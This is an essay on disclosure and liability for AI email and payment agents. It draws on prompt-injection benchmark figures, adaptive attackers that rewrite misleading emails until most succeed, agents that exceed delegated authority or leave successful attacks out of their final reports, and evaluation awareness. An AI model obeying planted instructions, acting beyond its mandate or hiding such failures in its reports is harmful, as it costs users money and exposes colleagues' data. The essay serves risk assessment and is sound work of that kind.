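A surgeon can tell a patient that, say, two in every hundred people who have her operation get a wound infection, though he can't tell her whether she will. She can consent without knowing the outcome because she knows what might go wrong and roughly how likely it is. If Ana is warned that an agent may believe false statements or follow hidden instructions, she knows what might go wrong, but not how likely it is or how much it could harm her.

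Hospitals can give such figures because they have counted infections among similar patients. To do the same for Ana, someone would have to know how many misleading items her agent will read, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success does. So far, researchers have mostly measured how often attacks succeed.

### How often planted instructions succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment the user didn't want.

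Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than fifteen against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

Anthropic also tested its models as browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios when the model reasoned before acting and in 15 when it didn't. No attack succeeded in auto mode, which here combines a filter on what the agent reads with a check on what it does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its title from that result.

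Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 test scenarios, but that doesn't show the risk is zero. If the scenarios had been a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of situations. Anthropic instead chose strong attacks and made sure the agent always saw them, so ordinary browsing is probably safer than the test.

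### What a fixed benchmark can tell her

A fixed benchmark is useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same attacks. If Ana is choosing between agents built on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the results are a good reason to prefer Opus 5. But the ranking can change with the test, as it did among Anthropic's own models.

| Model | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | Browser attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Browser attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
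|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark when Anthropic released it. But in the browser tests without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, the difference disappeared, so Ana would learn more from a test of the whole product than from a test of the model alone.

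Even a single model's failure rate varies with the attacks used. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition on which Gray Swan built its benchmark. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. The researchers also collected 2,679 successful attacks on various models and tried them all on Opus 4.5, where 2.5% worked. On another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's rate as 4.7% for one attempt and 63% within a hundred.

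An agent's risk figure depends on which attacks were tested, just as a surgeon's depends on which patients the hospital counted. But attackers can study a published defence and try something else, whereas a drug's side effects don't change when the manufacturer publishes them. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also tests with attackers that learn from their failures. In its coding tests, 0.56% of these attackers' attempts succeeded against Opus 5 (with reasoning and no safeguards), but with 200 attempts in each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

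Other features of the tests make agents look less safe than they are. Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew which action they had to cause, but a stranger writing to Ana would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange, not as the frequency of real-world attacks.

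A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Those audits covered behaviour in general, so they don't show that the prompt injection rates are wrong. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

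The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the two described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Ana can't assume that July's rates apply to them. She can't always compare companies either. In the safety documents available in spring 2026, VentureBeat found prompt injection tests for four kinds of use from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from Google.

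### From one attack to a year of email

A success rate is the share of attacks that succeed once they reach Ana's agent. To estimate her risk over a year, she also needs to know how many attacks will reach it.

If a share q of the items a user's agent reads carry an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability p, then any one item does harm with probability qp. The chance that none of N items does harm is (1 − qp)^N, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − qp)^N.

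An agent that reads 40 items every working day reads about 10,000 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one item in 1,000 carries an attack, or ten a year. Ana would then have about a 2% chance of at least one successful attack during the year at Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, and about a 27% chance at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%.

| Share of items carrying an attack (q) | Chance of a success in 10,000 items, p = 0.2% | Chance of a success in 10,000 items, p = 3.1% |
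|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.016% | 0.25% |

The share of items carrying an attack matters as much as the choice of model, but much less is known about it. The last row uses the best available measurement, from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones such as tutorials. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

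These injections mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, rather than people like Ana. Many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. Including two further sources, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were designed to extract confidential information. The real injections also worked less often than the best attacks in competitions. In trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received a page as plain text, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

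This is reassuring for someone whose agent looks up hotel prices, but it is little help in judging the risk from Ana's inbox, because the study covered public web pages and a person who wants money from her department can write to her directly. A search for suspicious phrases also can't find a false claim of approval, because it reads like any other sentence. The university's mail service or the provider might be able to estimate how many attacks arrive by email.

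The formula also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, but Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. An agent that resists a text once will probably resist the next copy, so ten copies of one attack are less likely to produce at least one success than ten different attacks. But if one copy succeeds, several others may succeed too.

The Gray Swan results show a similar pattern. If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time. The reported figure is 20%, so some combinations of task and attack must be much riskier than others, and Ana cannot tell how risky refunds are.

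When an attacker is determined, q is almost irrelevant. If someone targets Ana with fifteen different emails, the rates for fifteen attempts are a better guide than a share of all email. Her risk from that person alone would then be about 2% or 20%, assuming the attacks are as good as those in the benchmark.

Providers will find it harder than doctors to correct their estimates. Doctors see patients come back with infections, but a user may never notice that an attack has succeeded. In most scenarios in the competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. A provider that relied on complaints would miss many successful attacks.

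### How bad a success could be

The sum also leaves out severity, because every successful attack counts once, whether the agent marks an important email as read or sends a stranger the bank details of everyone who has claimed a refund.

Suppose the agent's limits keep the loss from any successful attack to £300. If the chance of such a loss is 2% a year, the department loses about £6 a year on average, which is a reasonable price for freeing up Ana's Fridays. If the agent can also forward the whole mailbox, nobody can estimate the expected loss in the same way, and much of the harm would fall on her colleagues.

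Severity is easier to describe in advance than probability because it depends largely on what the agent has permission to do. A provider that doesn't know how many dishonest messages Ana will receive can still tell her that the agent can't pay anyone who isn't on the department's list and, if true, that it can email anyone in the world. This puts the provider in a better position than a surgeon, who can't set a limit on the harm a complication will do.

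Severity also affects what the provider should mention. India's Supreme Court requires doctors to explain substantial risks but not remote ones, and a 2% chance could be either. Ana might reasonably ignore a 2% chance of losing £300, but she would want to hear about the same chance of exposing her colleagues' bank details.

### A false sentence in an ordinary email

The Gray Swan figures cover planted instructions. The email about the seventh refund contains none, only a statement that the department head has approved the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, to explain why such statements are so hard to guard against.

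According to this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. Each norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it may be shared, such as with the person's consent.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. For the seventh refund, the claimant makes the request, the finance system receives it, the department's money is at stake, and the action is a payment. The terms require the department head's approval. If the claimant is lying, he is lying only about that approval, and everything else in the email may be genuine.

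They argue from this that no fixed rule can stop every misleading context without also blocking some legitimate ones. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true. For example, a rule that allows refunds on a claimant's word will also pay liars, while a rule against them will block genuine refunds.

The main argument is informal, but an appendix proves a narrower version of it. In the proof, the agent sees exactly the same things on two Fridays, but the approval is real on one and false on the other. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must pay with the same probability, r, on both. It therefore pays the false claim with probability r and withholds the genuine payment with probability 1 − r. These error rates always add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces one only by increasing the other. For example, an agent that pays 90% of such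 claims will pay 90% of the false ones and withhold 10% of the genuine ones.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how often such pairs of Fridays occur, or even that they occur in every use of an agent, so Ana can't get a failure rate from it. An agent that pays every unsupported claim will make one mistake in 200 if one such claim in 200 is false, but it will pay far too many false claims if one in three is.

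The proof also gives the two errors equal weight, but Ana can weigh them differently. If the agent holds back a genuine payment, a colleague waits until Monday for his train fare. If it pays a false claim, the department may never get the money back. An agent that holds every unsupported claim makes as many errors of the first kind as possible, but those errors only delay payments.

Most importantly, the agent may be able to check. If it asks the department head or looks up the approval in the finance system, it can tell the two Fridays apart and the proof doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but reply that any method of checking covers only some of the unlimited contexts attackers can invent.

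This reply is much stronger for a general assistant than for an agent that only settles refunds. Nearly all of Ana's claims depend on one fact, which the department head knows. Asking him would expose most false claims of approval, unless he is mistaken or someone has broken into his account. An assistant that also accepts invitations, negotiates with hotels and decides which complaints are urgent has to rely on many claims that nobody can easily confirm. The narrower the agent's task, the better a provider can describe what might mislead it.

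### How much the rate can vary

Experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that a single risk figure would mean little for misleading emails of this kind. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an instruction that didn't authorise it to send anything and an email that wrongly suggested it could reply. Emails written in advance led it to reply in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the same model revised the email after each failure, the attack eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

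The conditions favoured the attacker, which could read the agent's standing instructions and had up to 45 attempts. The developers had also told the agent to act without asking when it judged an action appropriate, and the only wrong action it took was sending an email. But the attacker's best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4. A provider could truthfully have told a user that fewer than 1% of such emails mislead the agent, but the user would not have known from that figure what a persistent attacker could do.

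Safeguards against planted instructions may not help much either. In a test where two of Meta's detectors were given only the emails, they did about as well as guessing at telling the ones that claimed authority from their neutral counterparts. A very low rate in a test of planted instructions therefore shouldn't reassure Ana about false approvals.

The user's own instructions also affect the risk. In another experiment by the same researchers, this time with no attacker, a colleague's message combined a request the user had authorised with one that involved writing to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user added to her instructions that outside messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero.

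Experience with a user can also help. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated when it had no history of earlier requests, and 7.0% when it did. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Ana's agent may therefore be least reliable in the first week, before she has had a chance to learn how it behaves. The researchers also warn that someone who shapes those early exchanges could teach the agent the wrong limits.

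### What an honest disclosure could say

The agent's provider can tell Ana less about the likelihood of harm than a surgeon can tell a patient, and in some ways more about how bad the harm could be. Her consent can still be valid without knowing that likelihood, just as a patient can validly consent to a new drug with unknown side effects. But the provider has to make a reasonable effort to find out how likely harm is, admit what it still doesn't know, and not present a test result as her personal risk.

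The provider should distinguish planted instructions from false statements in its disclosure, because the evidence about the two is very different. It should also date its figures, describe what it tested, and send a new version when it changes the model. Few people remember a notice they clicked through at the start, so Ana should see the disclosure while she is choosing what the agent may do.

If her agent ran on Opus 5 and her department had set some limits, the disclosure might read:

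> This agent acts on emails you haven't read, and some may mislead it with hidden instructions or false statements, such as that a claim has been approved. In tests of the underlying model in July 2026, hidden instructions worked about once in 500 single attempts, and attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded about once in 50. We ran those tests without our extra safeguards. New attacks may work more often, and we don't know how many you will receive. We also have no reliable figure for how often the agent will believe a false statement. If it is misled, it can pay up to £300 to anyone on your department's list and send emails in your name to anyone, and we can't recall the payments or the emails. It can't forward your mailbox or add new payees. You can lower the risk by telling it to pay only claims whose approval is recorded in the finance system and to ask you about the rest, though some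 colleagues will then wait longer for their money. Its final report may not show that anything went wrong, so it's worth checking the payments themselves.

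## Who is bound, and who pays, when content misleads the agent?

Ana can read a disclosure like that one and know what could go wrong, but someone still has to bear the loss when it does. Her consent alone doesn't determine who that is. The law often binds people to things they never agreed to or knew about, and did so long before anyone delegated work to software.

### What the agent knew

Imputation is the rule that treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains it with the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard negotiates a purchase from the owner, Henry. Before the sale goes through, he learns that Maisie has a lien on the land (a legal claim, usually as security for a debt) that isn't in the public records. He doesn't tell Isabella because he fears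 she will pull out and he will lose his commission.

If Isabella had known about the lien, she would have taken the land subject to it. The law imputes Bernard's knowledge to her, so she takes it subject to the lien anyway. Without this rule, Maisie might have no remedy against anyone, since Bernard had no duty to protect her.

Isabella didn't consent to being treated as knowing what Bernard knew. Courts have traditionally justified this rule either by treating principal and agent as one person or by presuming that the agent passed on what he knew, as he had a duty to do. DeMott finds both reasons incomplete. If the two were one person, the agent would also be treated as knowing whatever the principal knows, but the rule doesn't work in that direction. The presumption doesn't explain why Isabella is bound even if she can prove that Bernard told her nothing, or if she had asked him not to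 tell her bad news.

DeMott herself justifies imputation by the principal's control over the agent. The principal chooses the agent, instructs him and decides what to reward. Here, Isabella's commission gave Bernard a reason to keep quiet. If an agent's knowledge didn't count as the principal's, principals could use agents to avoid learning awkward facts, then keep the deals that turned out well and plead ignorance about the others. Imputation gives principals a reason to choose agents carefully and make them report what they know. DeMott accepts that imputation can seem unfair to a principal who did both, but a rule based on fault would be harder to apply.

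The main exception is for agents who act against the principal. If Henry had bribed Bernard to keep quiet, Isabella would not be charged with Bernard's knowledge, because an outsider's bribe, not anything she had arranged, would have caused his silence. The exception doesn't help a principal who learns the facts and keeps the benefit, and it doesn't apply against an innocent person who dealt with the agent. For example, if Bernard sells one of Isabella's paintings to Junius as a Vermeer, knowing that it is a forgery, Isabella is liable to Junius for the fraud even if the forger was secretly paying Bernard.

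Imputation can also bind people to text they haven't seen. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute between homeowners and the roof shingle manufacturer Tamko. Tamko had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging, which only the homeowners' roofers had opened. The court held that the homeowners were bound because accepting the terms was incidental to buying the shingles, and the roofers' notice of the terms was imputed to the homeowners.

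### Does Ana know what her agent has read?

Imputation doesn't apply directly to Ana's agent, because software isn't an agent in law. Whether a court would reach the same result in another way is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit called Comet a tool, but it was deciding who had entered a website, not what the user knew. The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, considered writing a rule about the state of mind of people who use automated systems, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

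Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the company operating the software might be the user's legal agent. If so, a court could impute the company's knowledge to Ana, but it would first have to decide that a company knows whatever its software has processed.

There is also a good argument that a court could extend imputation to software by analogy. Ana is the department's agent in the ordinary legal sense, so when she reads an email about a claim, the department is treated as knowing its contents. Suppose a colleague mentions at the end of his email that the conference organisers have already paid for his train. If Ana reads this and pays him anyway, the department will have trouble claiming later that it paid by mistake. If only software reads the email and the department is not treated as knowing its contents, the department is better off because it automated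 the job. That would encourage the deliberate ignorance DeMott wants to prevent.

The argument from control is weaker for Ana than for Isabella. Ana chose her agent and could have limited what it did, but she didn't decide whether it reports its doubts or finishes the job without mentioning them. The provider decided that, so the provider may be responsible for the incentive that corresponds to Bernard's commission.

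If a court extended the rule, Ana wouldn't automatically be treated as knowing everything in her inbox. Imputation covers facts that are material to the agent's duties and that the agent knows or has reason to know. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent notices sawdust around a building's foundations, knows that it suggests termites and doesn't investigate, so the seller is treated as having reason to know about the termites. The missing proof of approval in the seventh claimant's email is a weaker warning, because many honest people also fail to attach it. It would be reasonable to treat Ana as knowing that nobody had confirmed the approval, but not that it was false.

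Human agents also forget, and the law doesn't treat a principal as knowing facts her agent no longer remembers when he acts. Some courts presume that an agent remembers what he learned recently. DeMott prefers this presumption because forgetting bad facts can be convenient. An AI agent might start each task with no memory of the last one, even though the provider kept a full log. A court could use the log to check whether the sentence about the train was in the text the model was processing when it paid.

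Prompt injection resembles Henry's bribe. If a hidden command makes Ana's agent conceal something from her, an outsider caused the agent's silence, and by analogy she shouldn't be treated as knowing what it concealed. But if the command makes her agent book a room at a hotel that had nothing to do with the attack, the hotel's position is like Junius's.

### What other people could reasonably believe

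The hotel might argue that the agent had apparent authority. According to the American Law Institute's Restatement, such authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Apparent authority can bind a principal to an act she had forbidden.

The seventh claimant can't use this argument if he lied. He would have known that the department head hadn't approved his claim, so he couldn't reasonably have believed that anyone was authorised to pay it. The department could then ask for its money back.

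Suppose instead that he is honest, and the agent emails him from Ana's account to say that the department will pay for an extra night. He books the hotel. Ana had told the agent never to promise money, but he couldn't have known that. The department had put her in charge of claims, and she had let the agent answer them in her name, so he would have a good case for payment.

Telling the agent to stop wouldn't necessarily protect Ana in future. Apparent authority lasts as long as the other person can reasonably believe the agent is authorized, so she may have to tell the people it has dealt with that it isn't. She could also have the agent add a line to its emails saying that it can't approve spending. Anyone who read that line could hardly rely on the agent's promise of an extra night.

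Online, it may be difficult to trace the belief to the user. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a shop may see only an order from a recognised platform, not the user's instructions, so its belief may depend mostly on what the platform has told it. Even without apparent authority, a user can be liable under § 2.05 of the Restatement if she carelessly caused the belief, or knew about it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. The other party must have justifiably relied on the belief and been left worse off. Under this rule, whether the user was careful matters far more than whether she consented.

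### What Ana's silence means

A principal can also become bound afterwards by ratifying, or accepting, an act the agent had no authority to do. Under the Restatement's definition, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, the act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised.

Ratification requires more knowledge than most of the law discussed here. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts. Under § 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification doesn't bind someone who didn't realise they lacked those facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

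On Friday, Ana reads that her agent has paid seven refunds and closes the report. She hasn't ratified the seventh, because she doesn't know that the only evidence that anyone had approved it was the claimant's word. Replying "Great, thanks" wouldn't have ratified it either, because she would have thought she was approving seven ordinary payments.

DeMott describes a case that shows how careful courts can be about finding ratification. A lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client got $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by taking it he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to conclude this without investigating the facts further, because nothing the client signed said that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

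On Tuesday, the department head tells Ana that he never approved the seventh claim. From then on, her silence could count as consent. Silence alone isn't enough, even from someone who knows everything, but it can be when past dealings give the other party reason to expect an objection. Knowingly keeping a benefit can also show consent. But the money is the department's, so someone with the power to approve the claim has to decide whether to accept the payment.

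A principal who ratifies a transaction must accept all of its terms with the third party. If Ana's agent books the wrong hotel and she decides to keep the room, she can't reject the cancellation terms. Ratifying normally also releases the agent from the principal's claims, but American law makes an exception when the principal ratifies only to avoid a loss. So if the AI provider counts as Ana's agent, she could use a room she can't cancel and still bring a claim against the provider.

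### Contracts that nobody read

Websites bind people to unread terms every day. The law professor Karl Llewellyn gave the best-known justification for enforcing unread terms in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that a customer who signs a printed form specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed and to the general type of deal. She also gives "blanket assent" to the remaining terms, as long as they aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the reasonable meaning of what the parties discussed. Because of these limits, blanket assent is closer to broad consent than to blanket consent, despite its name.

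Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, argue that Llewellyn's theory should apply equally online, along with the doctrines courts already use against unconscionable terms and terms that defeat reasonable expectations. Courts need some way to decide which unread terms to enforce, and Llewellyn's limits are a sensible start, even if critics are right that nobody "assents" to a term she has never read. Under those limits, courts would enforce a rental site's ordinary cleaning fee, but probably not a line saying that the deposit doesn't count towards the rental, if the deposit was paid for that purpose.

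AI agents create a new difficulty for this theory because Llewellyn was writing about customers who don't read, and an agent can read every line in seconds. If the agent's reading counts as Ana's, a company could argue that she knew about and accepted even its harshest terms. She would then have less protection than a customer who scrolled past them herself. This would be a bad result, because the agent may not have known which terms she would mind.

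American law does not invalidate a contract merely because no human looked at it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under § 14, as it appears in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* (2000), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Ordinary law still governs the contract's terms, so Ana could argue that a particular term was unconscionable.

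Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Article 8 then prevents the other party from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. The article is in square brackets because countries can leave it out. In its guide, UNCITRAL says some thought a special rule unnecessary or even undesirable, since it might interfere with existing contract law. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does, and treats article 8 as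 softening it. According to the guide, the article covers outside interference as well as systems that work as designed but do something surprising.

This would help most when the other party itself misled the agent. A site that hides a command to buy the premium package knows that the customer doesn't expect to buy it. If a stranger hid the command in a review and the hotel didn't know, the second condition isn't met, and the customer must rely on other law, such as the rules on mistake.

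Under the first condition, a provider that honestly warns Ana about hidden instructions might make it harder for her to escape a contract. According to the guide, information given to the user about how the system works may be relevant to what she could reasonably have expected. The guide also notes that users may not readily understand such information, which reduces this problem. Courts could reduce it further by asking whether she could have expected this particular purchase, because a general warning wouldn't have led her to expect it.

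The parties can agree on different rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses that want to do so, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

### What providers and payment rules say

The Model Law doesn't affect any claim a user has against her provider. Such a claim depends largely on the provider's terms, which she probably hasn't read.

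OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares "on your behalf". Users must give the agent clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review what it does. They are also responsible for its purchases, and must promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider. Anthropic's terms likewise make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning those taken on their behalf and based on their inputs.

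Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company provides its services "as is" and limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240. The limit applies only as far as the law allows. Separate terms cover business customers and people who live in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

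If an agent obeyed a hidden command, its user could argue that the agent wasn't acting on her behalf. The provider would answer that the clause covers whatever the agent does in her account. Llewellyn's test seems useful here. It isn't unreasonable to ask a user to answer for the ordinary mistakes of a tool she chose and instructed. Making her answer for an agent that a stranger has turned against her comes much closer to undermining the deal, since she was paying for an agent to work for her.

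OpenAI refers users with payment errors to their banks, but payment law may not help them much. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of her credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not treat transfers by someone the consumer gave access to as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop them.

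A purchase by a misled agent will probably count as authorised, either because the agent is just a tool and no other person made the purchase, or because the provider counts as the person who made it and the user had given the provider access. The user may be able to dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrive, which would help if the shop was fake. The second statute covers only consumers' accounts, so it wouldn't protect the department.

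FBT Gibbons gives an example of a dispute without fraud. An office manager tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. That brand is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new shop and pays extra for overnight delivery. The office disputes the charge, but the shop can show that the account was genuine, the payment was valid and the product was delivered. Systems for reversing card payments check for stolen cards and hijacked accounts, and FBT Gibbons doubts that they can deal well with a genuine agent that went beyond its instructions.

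Payment rules can put the loss on someone other than the person who authorised the payment. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse, up to a limit, most consumers who are tricked into sending bank transfers to fraudsters, even though these consumers authorised the transfers themselves. The rule gives payment firms a reason to stop the fraud.

### Where the loss should fall

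If consent doesn't decide who pays, a fair rule should at least consider who could have prevented the loss and who agreed to bear it.

| Who might pay | What they could have done | What they agreed to bear |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Set limits, say what counts as approval, check payments | The agent's actions, under terms that few users read |
| The provider | Make the agent harder to mislead, offer limits, flag doubtful claims | Very little beyond a year's fees |
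| The third party | Not lie or, if innocent, question a strange order | The ordinary risks of its business |

The person who misled the agent should pay first. He could have prevented the loss by being honest, and it doesn't matter whether he agreed to bear it. The seventh claimant works for the university, so the department knows where to find him. Someone who plants commands on websites will usually be much harder to find, and the loss then has to fall on somebody who did nothing dishonest.

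An innocent third party should rarely bear the loss. A hotel can't see what Ana told her agent or what else the agent has read, and if it had to refund every booking a stranger caused, it might stop accepting agents. The exception is an obviously wrong order, such as forty nights for a two-day conference. The hotel could prevent that loss by asking one question, and article 8 would give it a reason to ask.

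Deciding whether the user or the provider should pay is harder. Losses from planted commands should fall mainly on the provider, because it can see attacks on many customers, fix a weakness for all of them at once and spread the remaining losses through its prices, whereas Ana can't make the model any better at resisting. But she can limit the damage by accepting a payment ceiling, and she would have little reason to do so if the provider paid for everything. Careful customers would also end up paying for careless ones.

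One solution is to make the provider pay for losses from planted commands, except for any part the user could have avoided by accepting a limit she knowingly turned down. Suppose the provider clearly offered the department a £300 limit, the department refused it, and an attacker took £2,000. The provider would pay £300 and the department £1,700. If the provider had never offered a limit, it would pay the full £2,000. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the customer would bear almost all of the loss.

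When the content contains false statements, who pays should depend more on what the user told the agent. If Ana had written "pay only claims with a recorded approval" and the agent had paid the seventh claim anyway, the provider should pay, because its product failed to follow her instruction. But she only told the agent to settle the refunds. She and the department knew the rule about approval and could have stated it in one sentence, while the provider couldn't have known it. So if the claimant can't repay the money, the department should bear the loss.

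If Ana used the agent without permission, the department then has a reasonable case for recovering the money from her. If the department gave her the agent and never told her to set a rule about approval, it was at least as careless as she was, and it would be unfair to make her pay.
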